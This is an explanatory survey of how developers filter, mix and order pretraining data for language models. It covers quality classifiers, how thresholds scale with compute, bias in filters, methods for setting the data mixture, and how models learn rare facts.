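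Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu from such grades. They had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then fitted a linear regression to predict a page's grade from its embedding. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Keeping pages with a rounded score of 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, as *GneissWeb* (2025) reports. The team chose 3 because it best balanced results on tests of knowledge and reasoning with results on other tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short passage.

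DCLM's classifier learns from examples instead of grades. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a fastText model to distinguish about 200,000 good documents from as many ordinary web pages. The good documents were popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The team kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. FastText is fast because it uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Gowtham and colleagues found that it could classify 100 billion tokens in half an hour, while a small BERT model, which takes context into account, took 21.5 hours.

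The choice of examples of good text had a large effect. With examples from Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.7 on 22 language tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0. With the Reddit and OpenHermes examples, it averaged 41.0. In tests on smaller models, filtering with this simple classifier also gave better results than having a language model judge whether each page would be useful (30.2 against 28.6).

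The FLUX pipeline (Gowtham et al., 2026) keeps a page if it passes either of two fastText classifiers. One is DCLM's classifier with a stricter threshold, and the other selects pages similar to benchmark questions.

| Corpus | What the classifier keeps | Share kept | Scores without and with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more | 9% of tokens | MMLU: 33 and 37; ARC (school science): 46 and 57 |
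| DCLM | Pages that resemble the chosen examples | 10% of documents | Average of 22 tasks: 27.5 and 30.2 |
| FLUX | Pages that pass either classifier | 27% of tokens | Average score: 45.5 and 48.2 |

The scores in different rows come from different tests and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. In a direct comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's corpus and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. FLUX's lead over DCLM is much smaller. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% on MMLU with FLUX and 32.0% with DCLM, although with FLUX it reached DCLM's average score using about a third less compute. Even this comparison gives FLUX an advantage, because its developers built its second classifier from the training questions of the nine benchmarks they used to evaluate FLUX.

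Some developers now use several scores for each document. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters to give each page nine scores, including coherence, logic and educational value. They combine the writing scores with a harmonic mean, so that one serious flaw counts heavily. For example, scores of 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 1.7. For code, JD.com had a large model grade each sample ten times and used the lowest grade to train its small scorer, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash*.

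### What the score measures

It is tempting to think that a classifier like DCLM's finds the web pages most similar to the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it does something slightly different. An ideal classifier ranks a document by the ratio

p(document | good examples) / p(document | ordinary web)

Suppose that one kind of page makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, and another makes up 5% of both. The ratio is 10 for the first and 1 for the second, so the classifier scores the first higher, even though the second is five times as common among the good examples. A page's score depends on how rare its kind is on the web as well as how common it is among the examples.

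This explains an odd result in their experiments. As they filtered more strictly, models with 350 million parameters usually scored better on school science questions but often became worse at predicting the "good" text. The filter had in effect selected the part of the good text that looked least like the web, which happened to be closer to the tests. In another experiment, they used a classifier to select a fifth of a web corpus as a new good set. A model trained directly on that fifth scored 50.1%. When they instead used it to train a second classifier, and trained a model on only the top 1% of the web, the score rose to 53.8%. Collecting more text like the good examples may therefore help less than using those examples to filter a larger corpus.

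Agreement with human judgement is a poor guide to which classifier will work best. Reflection's staff picked a small set of web pages whose quality was obvious to a person but probably hard for a classifier to judge. Given one good and one bad page from this set, DCLM's classifier ranked the good one higher 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, where chance would give 50%. Yet both had clearly improved benchmark scores. Reflection therefore also compared classifiers by training models with them. Its own classifier, trained on a large model's labels for several hundred thousand pages, had a compute multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's. A developer using DCLM's classifier would therefore need 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on Reflection's general web text.

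### Selecting text by its effect

Filtering is meant to produce a better model, so a developer could try to measure how much each document improves one. Influence methods estimate this from gradients, which describe how the model's loss changes as its parameters change. If g_doc is the gradient of the loss on a document and g_target is the gradient of the loss on some target questions, a small training step of size η on the document changes the target loss by about −η(g_target · g_doc). A document scores well if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the questions.

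Gradient-based scoring estimates how much training on each document in a corpus would improve a partly trained model's performance on a set of target questions. Calculating a document's gradient takes as much computation as training on it, so scoring FineWeb with a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as training DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model took. Developers therefore score a sample and train a model that needs less computation to predict the remaining scores. The estimates apply only to one model at one point in its training. They also treat each document separately, so ten pages that contain the same fact can all score highly, even though the second adds much less than the first.

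*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses similarity to the target tasks as a substitute that needs less compute. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), embeds more than 14,000 training questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, then ranks the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a page that closely matches one chemistry question scores higher than a page vaguely related to hundreds. The team then trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample and runs it on the whole corpus. Most of the compute goes into embedding the sample, which is less than 0.1% of the corpus, and the single fastText pass.

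On one web corpus, matching BETR's performance took 1.8 times as much compute with DCLM's classifier and 4.7 times as much with no quality filter. The gain over no filter varied by test. On a second corpus, training without a filter took 10.4 times as much compute to match BETR on an easy set of science questions, but only 1.8 times as much on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. The team suggests that facts are concentrated in particular documents, which a filter can select, while general skill with language comes from almost any text.

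BETR predictably improves a model at the benchmarks its developers target, but can leave it weak at others. When they targeted only PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Targeting MMLU itself gave 53%. Targeting all ten benchmarks avoided such extremes, but the model still did worse than DCLM's on 39 other benchmarks (44.2 against 46.3). Targeting those 39 instead gave 46.4 on them and about the same score as DCLM on the original ten. A broad set of targets therefore seems much safer than a narrow one. The experiments covered only English text, without code, and did not test whether the gains last through post-training.

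The BETR results also raise doubts about whether general quality exists. DCLM's classifier and the version of BETR that targeted the 39 benchmarks agreed on only 32% of their top documents, yet the models trained on their selections had nearly equal ability. A larger classifier predicted BETR's scores more accurately than fastText did (82% against 75%) but selected slightly worse training data, and the team could not explain why.

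Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, score documents using the links between sites rather than the text. They use a Common Crawl graph of 13.9 million hosts and 440 million links. One of their measures, betweenness, counts how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Facebook and Google score very high, and a small dance company's site scores close to zero. Calculating betweenness took less than six hours on four H100 chips, and developers can reuse the scores for any corpus from the same crawl.

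Favouring central hosts raised scores on symbolic reasoning by 1.4 points over random selection, while favouring peripheral hosts helped with facts and common sense. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on half of each averaged 41.4% on 23 tasks, against 39.8% for random selection. Adding DCLM's quality scores raised the average to 43.8%. The method is crude because it gives every page on a host the same score, whether the page is a careful essay or spam. Another link-based measure, PageRank, scores a page by the links it receives from other well-linked pages. In DCLM's tests, it did worse than no quality filter (26.1 against 27.5). Link-based selection also cannot recover the badly connected sites that Common Crawl's own ranking left out.

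### How much better corpora have helped

An experiment from September 2026 compared the gains from better data with those from better model design. The researchers took a published training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in network structure, optimiser and training schedule. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose builders trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

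The researchers trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best split between parameters and tokens for each combination of recipe and corpus. At about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated each compute multiplier by dividing the older corpus or recipe's budget by the smallest budget at which the newer one matched its score.

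| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 times |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 times |

The multiplier for data was therefore about three times the multiplier for model design. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the corpus to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, whereas the researchers' estimate for changing both at once, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Either the gains overlap a good deal when measured in compute, or the estimates are less precise than they appear.

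The researchers give several reasons for caution. Their largest compute budget was about a hundred-millionth of that reported for GPT-6 Astra. Small models have little capacity, so careful data selection probably helps them more than it would help large ones. Much model research also aimed to make large training runs possible by preventing crashes and instability, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. The researchers tuned the learning rate but few other settings, and choosing a different recipe or corpus for each year would have changed the results.

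The easy tests also favour some corpora over others. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions, code and medical papers, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text hardly helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The result for data may also be too high, because builders have spent years choosing filters that improve scores on similar tests. BETR's gains ranged from 1.8 to 10.4 depending on the test, which shows how much this could matter.

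Most of the seven corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, so the twelvefold gain came largely from choosing better text from a limited stock. The researchers point out that the gains from better selection are limited. They did not test synthetic data, work by paid experts or new sources of text. These results do not justify projecting another twelvefold gain by 2031.

### Why the best threshold depends on compute

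Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens of deduplicated text and enough compute to train on 20 trillion. Keeping the best tenth leaves 2 trillion tokens, so the developer must train on them ten times to use all the compute. Keeping the best half leaves 10 trillion, which requires only two passes. The looser filter lets in worse pages, but the model learns less from each repeated pass. If the developer had enough compute for only 2 trillion tokens, it could keep the best tenth and repeat nothing.

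In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that, for models that match images with captions, larger compute budgets called for looser filters. They fitted separate scaling laws to pools of better and worse data, then combined the laws to predict the best mixture for each budget. Earlier filters had used the same threshold whatever the budget.

Mizrahi and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, even when no text was repeated. The best share of tokens to keep was about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10% at 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarised it as

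share kept (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much text. DCLM's developers compared thresholds at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, where the formula gives 11%, and chose 10%. The agreement is encouraging, though the corpora and classifiers were different. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far beyond the experiments and below the budgets of the largest models today. It assumes, however, that model size and data grow together. When the team trained a model of fixed size on more and more text, the best filter loosened much more slowly. A developer who overtrains a small model should therefore probably filter more strictly than the formula suggests, as long as there is enough good text.

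In its tests for Beam, Reflection accounted for repetition by shrinking the corpus along with each test run, so that small models repeated their text about as often as the final model would. It divided the English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest test models, and keeping the top six for the largest. Because the final run would be much larger, Reflection kept nine, or 45% of the text. To make the cutoff more gradual, it repeated the best tiers up to about twice and used the lower ones less, which was about 10% more compute-efficient than using all nine equally.

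Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They compared an unfiltered random sample of Common Crawl, 670 million tokens in all languages, with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept 50% of the tokens and the strictest, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2%. They trained models of increasing size for increasing numbers of passes over each dataset, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of English text. The unfiltered text gave the highest loss when compute was low, but the lowest loss when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

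Large models can apparently keep junk from interfering with what they learn from other text. In one experiment, adding web pages with their words in random order made models with 15 million parameters worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the normal text two to one. A scrambled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together.

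For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's collection and estimated that unfiltered text would win at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is uncertain because 240 trillion tokens is 24,000 times the largest pool they tested, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. It is also much higher than the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at which BETR's formula reaches 100%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mizrahi and colleagues started with text that others had already cleaned, while Mohri and colleagues included everything. Together, the results suggest that the largest developers should already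 be using quality classifiers less strictly than DCLM did, while still removing the worst web text.

### Bias in quality filters

A classifier trained on educational pages also changes the mix of subjects in the corpus. Penedo and colleagues found that after filtering, FineWeb-Edu had larger shares of education, history and politics, and smaller shares of business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A page that explains how to dispute an insurance bill may be accurate and useful but look nothing like a school lesson. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on a single score narrows a corpus in this way and pushes out rare knowledge, so they add a diversity score when choosing documents. Their corpus improved average results by 1.8% over several others, but they also changed the cleaning and deduplication, so the diversity score accounts for only part of the gain.

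Filters can also disadvantage people who write informally or in a dialect. A model trained on the unfiltered FineWeb was better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu at predicting tweets in African-American English and posts from Reddit. It was also better at predicting text from 4chan and other forums known for abuse, so the same filter reduced exposure to both harmful writing and an ordinary dialect. These comparisons show what the models learned less well, not how the classifier scored individual tweets. Still, a classifier will probably mark down a dialect if few of its highly graded training examples use it, because the dialect's vocabulary and grammar become signs of low quality, whatever the writer is saying.

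Developers can reduce this bias by choosing different examples. DCLM's included informal Reddit posts because they explained something well. For Beam, Reflection sampled rare formats more heavily when it trained its classifier, and tested it on well-written pages about taboo subjects, which a classifier may reject for their topic alone. (Deliberately removing dangerous subjects is a separate decision.)

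False statements are harder to catch when they are well written. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents said so. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and used a language model to check the pages against the correct answers. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so ordinary errors are probably too rare to do much damage in these subjects. But a small number of malicious documents can pass any of these filters if they are written to look like good text.

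## Choosing the mixture of sources and the order of training

After filtering the documents, the developer has to decide how much of the training run to give each source. By default, each source would get a share proportional to its size. In Beam's corpus, that would be about 40% English web text, 26% code, 20% science, technology and mathematics, and 12% web text in other languages. A developer who wants a model that is better at programming or at Korean has to change these proportions.

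Raising one source's share of the training mixture lowers the shares of the others and can mean repeating that source more often. If a source of N tokens makes up a share p of a run of R tokens, the model sees it pR/N times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's pretraining ran for 23.8 trillion tokens. With 13.7 trillion unique tokens, the average document appeared 1.7 times. Giving code half of the run would have meant 3.3 passes over the code.

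The mixture can have a large effect on some test scores and little effect on others. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. Scores on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, ranged from 18.9 to 33.5, while scores on a test of social common sense ranged only from 32.4 to 33.9.

Developers first set each source's share by judgement. OpenAI raised Wikipedia's share in GPT-3's training data because it considered the text high-quality. But Liu and colleagues found that general web text correlated more strongly with good test scores than Wikipedia did, which casts doubt on intuition as a guide. JD.com still had people help set the proportions for JoyAI-LLM Flash, and gave code and agent tasks about 30% of the fine-tuning data (*JoyAI-LLM Flash*).

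### Fitting a mixture with small models

RegMix chooses the mixture by regression instead of judgement. Liu and colleagues first drew 512 random mixtures of the 17 sources, some of them extreme, and trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each. They measured each model's loss on a target, in this case general web text. They then used LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to fit a function that predicts this loss from each source's share of the mixture.

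The fitted function can predict the loss for a million new mixtures in under ten seconds. The team averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of the resulting mixture. This model had a lower loss than any of the 64 models trained on other mixtures. The 512 small runs together took about 2% of the compute of one large run.

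DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one or two small runs, but it changes the sources' shares during training. A source gains share when the small model does badly on it compared with a reference model (*FastMix*, 2026). The large model then trains on the resulting mixture. DoReMi therefore needs no target test, whereas RegMix finds the best mixture for whichever target the developer picks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute, and its small runs can all happen at the same time.

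Nvidia's Nemotron-CLIMB (2025) reduces the number of training runs needed by searching for a mixture in rounds. After each round, it samples more mixtures from the region that looks best so far, as *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes.

The Allen Institute for AI developed a similar method while building Olmo 3. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested choices that earlier methods had made with little explanation. It found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and it recommends at least three runs per source plus three more, which is 195 runs for 64 sources. Using 30-million-parameter models and 3 billion tokens per run, those 195 runs take about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.04% of the compute for pretraining Olmo 3 7B.

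Olmix fits a separate function for each of 52 tests in mathematics, code and question answering:

predicted error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … )

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares, and a negative coefficient means that more of that source helps. The method then looks for the mixture with the lowest average error, with a limit on how often any source repeats (four times in most experiments). It also penalises mixtures that differ greatly from the natural proportions. This penalty worsened the predictions for small models but improved the results for 1-billion-parameter models, presumably because an exact optimum fits the quirks of the small runs.

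The repetition limit considerably changes the mixture the method chooses. As Chen and colleagues loosened the limit, the share of web pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell. The method had apparently used so much literature only because better sources were in short supply.

Developers also keep adding and revising sources, which would normally mean repeating the search for the best mixture. Olmix can avoid a full repeat by freezing the proportions among the unchanged sources and treating them as one source. If three old sources had shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new search gives them 40% in total, their shares become 10%, 10% and 20%. Over five updates to the corpus, this method took 216 small training runs and improved on natural proportions by 11.6%, compared with 832 runs and 12.2% for repeating the full search. A closely related version reached the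 natural mixture's final score in a third of the training steps. These gains were measured on models with 1 billion parameters, using the same 52 tests that the method optimises.

### When the smaller source has to be repeated

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of medical text and unlimited web text, and wants the lowest loss on medicine. Assume that a fresh medical token is worth five web tokens. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use a formula for how repetition reduces this value. After r passes, N tokens of scarce text count as

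N × [1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

fresh tokens, where a larger k means that repeats keep their value for longer. If k is 5, a medical token on its ninth pass is worth 5 × e^(−8/5), or almost exactly one web token. The developer should therefore stop after about nine passes, or 900 million tokens, and fill the rest of the run with web text.

| Length of run | Best share of medical text | Passes over it |
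|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens | 100% | 5 |
| 1.8 billion tokens | 50% | 9 |
| 9 billion tokens | 10% | 9 |

A developer who ran only the shortest test would conclude that the model should train only on medical text. In the 9-billion-token run, that would mean 90 passes through the medical text, equivalent to training on about 3 billion web tokens, while a mixture with 10% medical text is equivalent to 10.6 billion. If the supply of medical text were unlimited, training only on it would be best for runs of every length.

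The example uses invented numbers and leaves out a term in Sedova and colleagues' full law that depends directly on the share. In their more than 2,000 training runs, with models of up to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes rose slowly with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. They also calculated how much training each law would waste by recommending the wrong share. The median was 26% of tokens for their law and 88% for a law that treats repeated text as new.

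In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real mixtures. They combined WikiText, 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best articles, with web text from FineWeb, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on similar articles. In the first set of tests, they shortened the training run but kept all of WikiText. In the second, they also cut WikiText by the same factor to keep the number of repeats the same, as Reflection did when it tested Beam's filters. The results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters were as follows.

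| Length of run | Best share, all of WikiText available | Best share, WikiText cut in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million tokens | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

The shortest ordinary test missed the best share of WikiText, 15%, by 85 percentage points. Cutting WikiText in proportion to the test's length reduced the error to 10 points, giving a prediction of 5%. Zhou and colleagues call this near-optimal, which seems generous, since it is only a third of the best share and even 10% was measurably worse than 15%. Ordinary tests became as accurate when the team fitted a trend through four test lengths, but together these used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

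Cutting the source backfired for the smallest model tested, which had 30 million parameters. It needed about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of the articles was too little to learn from. This is a problem for methods such as Olmix, which rely on models of that size.

### Do the mixtures hold for larger models?

RegMix assumes that a mixture that beats another in a small model will also beat it in a large one. Liu and colleagues tested this by predicting how their 64 larger models would rank. The predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

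Chen and colleagues got a less encouraging result for very small models. The correlation with models of 1 billion parameters was about 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. They also found from RegMix's published code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain the disagreement.

A correlation of 0.90 can still leave important errors in the ranking. The mixtures in these tests vary widely, so a small model's results can give a mostly correct ranking just by separating bad mixtures from reasonable ones. Developers usually have to choose among several good mixtures, which is harder.

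Models of different sizes benefit from different mixtures of data. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The medium model achieved about 42% of the total reduction in loss between the small and large models on mathematics, but only about 23% on knowledge, so knowledge depended more on the increase from medium to large. Their law therefore gives larger models more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. A developer who copied the best mixture from a small model would give a larger one too little knowledge data and too much mathematics and code.

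Small models may also be too weak to show any benefit from difficult material. *Decouple Searching from Training* warns that tiny models give inaccurate guidance when developers tune mathematics and code together, because the models have not been trained enough to do either.

The settings of the small runs also affect which corpus looks best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM's corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version, using models of 125 million parameters. DCLM's corpus gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and worse results at a slightly higher one. Across 23 corpora that differed in mixture, filtering or deduplication, the small models ranked the data very differently from carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters. Making the small models' learning rate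 at least thirty times lower raised the correlation between the two rankings above 0.95. At such low rates, the result depends mainly on whether the data move the parameters in a useful direction, and much less on how well the learning rate suits each corpus.

Some mixtures chosen with small models also work well in much larger ones. *ProMix* (2026) chose shares of robot recordings with a 15-million-parameter model, and these shares still beat equal shares by 7–11% in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though equal shares are easy to beat. Together, the results suggest using small models to rule out poor mixtures, then adjusting for model size and data repetition before the final run.

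### What developers save for the end

In early pretraining, a developer needs trillions of tokens and must use most of the text it has. Mid-training is much shorter, so a limited amount of excellent text can make up a larger share of it. For example, 100 billion tokens of worked mathematics would be 0.7% of K2-Horizon's pretraining but 5% of its mid-training. The model trains on each document once in either case, but in mid-training the documents are closer together and the model has less time afterwards to forget them.

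JD.com trained JoyAI-LLM Flash in a typical order. The first stage used broad text, the second added much more code and mathematics, and the third used only the best material, over 60% of it generated by models. Long documents came last. Until then, the model processed 4,096 tokens at a time, which takes less compute per token than the 128,000 it finished with. Reflection split Beam's mid-training into two stages and chose data whose answers a program could check, including competitive programming and software engineering.

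Two controlled comparisons show that the choice of mid-training mixture matters. Li, Gu and Zhang fitted their law on models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token, then used it to choose a mid-training mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The larger model scored up to 3% better on benchmarks than with mixtures chosen by earlier methods, and the search took about half as much compute. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to find a mixture, then applied it unchanged to a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a hand-tuned mixture.

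Both experiments compared different data at the same point in training, so they provide little evidence on whether saving data for late in training helps. DCLM-7B made a large gain when it was trained on table-rich pages in the last part of its run, which shows that a late stage can add a missing skill quickly. To show that adding the pages late is better than adding them earlier, a developer would have to train a second model with the same pages spread through the whole run.

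### Ordering documents from easy to hard

Curriculum learning sorts the training examples by difficulty, with the easiest first. The rationale is that a model cannot learn much from a proof before it has learned the vocabulary and the basic steps. The objection is that a model that finishes on hard material may lose some of what it learned from easy material, whereas a shuffled corpus includes both throughout training.

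Staged recipes such as JD.com's move from general facts towards long chains of reasoning. Their success is weak evidence that a curriculum ordered by difficulty helps, because each stage also changes the quality of the text, its sources and the learning rate. JD.com was not consistent about ordering. It chose not to use a curriculum in fine-tuning and trained on all the examples together. For long sequences of code, it put the files of half the repositories in logical order, with each file after the ones it depends on, and shuffled the files of the other half for variety. It described these choices without testing them against the alternatives.

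The learning rate makes it difficult to test the order of training fairly. By the end of JoyAI-LLM Flash's mid-training, it had fallen to a tenth of its peak, so the last documents changed the parameters much less than the same documents would have earlier. If a curriculum fails under such a schedule, the cause may be the small updates rather than the order. Wang and colleagues' results support this concern, since a much smaller change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two corpora.

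## What a model does not learn when the corpus leaves it out

Some gaps in a training corpus do little harm, because a model can work out the answer from other things it has learned. For example, it can add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in the corpus. But it cannot work out the year a particular company was founded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls facts of this kind incompressible. Even if the model can narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Such facts have to be in the training text, usually more than once.

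### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much repetition matters. They took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. Each tenfold increase in documents therefore added about 10 percentage points. (These counts are generous, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.)

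People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about the rarest subjects, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test the cause directly, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

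Adding another general web corpus would probably not have helped much, because a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. The team ranked the questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Accuracy on rare facts rose with model size, but so slowly that the paper estimates a model would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ parameters to reach high accuracy. The lower figure is about 600 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

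### Rare things in pictures

Models that handle images show the same pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, from common objects to bird species, appeared in five collections of captioned images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. The study then tested 10 models that match images with text and 24 that generate images.

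Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of it. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds some number of points, gaining the same number again requires going to 10,000. The pattern remained without the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, so near copies of the test images did not explain it. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

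The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty image-and-text models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, an early sign that the relationship between how often a concept appears in the training data and how well a model recognises it is not fixed.

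### How far larger models have closed the gap

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. A program then checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against academic databases. For 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, they fitted

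quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across four model families, and 74–94% within a single family.

In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times the parameters scored about 0.22 higher, while ten times as many works on a topic added only about 0.08. Making the model ten times larger therefore helped about as much as having 600 times as many works on the topic. The comparison is rough, because a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn, and because each model chose which references to give. But it suggests that a developer who cannot find more text on a rare subject can make up for much of the shortage with a larger model.

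A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For instance, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

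OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning step by step before answering. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

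This is a large change from BLOOM, and it makes the estimate of 10¹⁵ parameters look much too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a favourable case because nearly every developer includes it in the training data, many repeat it during training, and other sites copy it. The rare facts in this test came from Wikipedia articles with few visitors. A model may well have missed many facts that appear only once, such as in a scanned report.

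Retrieval, or looking up documents when a user asks a question, closes most of the remaining gap for facts that are online. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 and GPT-5 scored 52.3 without tools. With tools such as search, scores were nearly perfect. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that giving a model the right Wikipedia paragraph removed its disadvantage on rare facts. However, their search program was slightly worse at finding rare facts, and no search can find a document that is not online.

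### Languages with little text

If a language has little text online, a corpus collected from the web will lack many facts, along with that language's idioms, local law and ordinary conversation. Stan cites figures from the web-survey company W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, English at nearly half, Spanish at 6% and Japanese at 5%. W3Techs counts websites rather than words, so a site with a million pages counts the same as one with ten. The figures also leave out text inside apps. Japanese has roughly a tenth as many speakers as Chinese but nearly four times the share, so the 1.3% probably reflects where Chinese speakers write more than how much they write. The low share is still a problem for a developer who depends on the open web, and China's dataset plan is partly a response to it.

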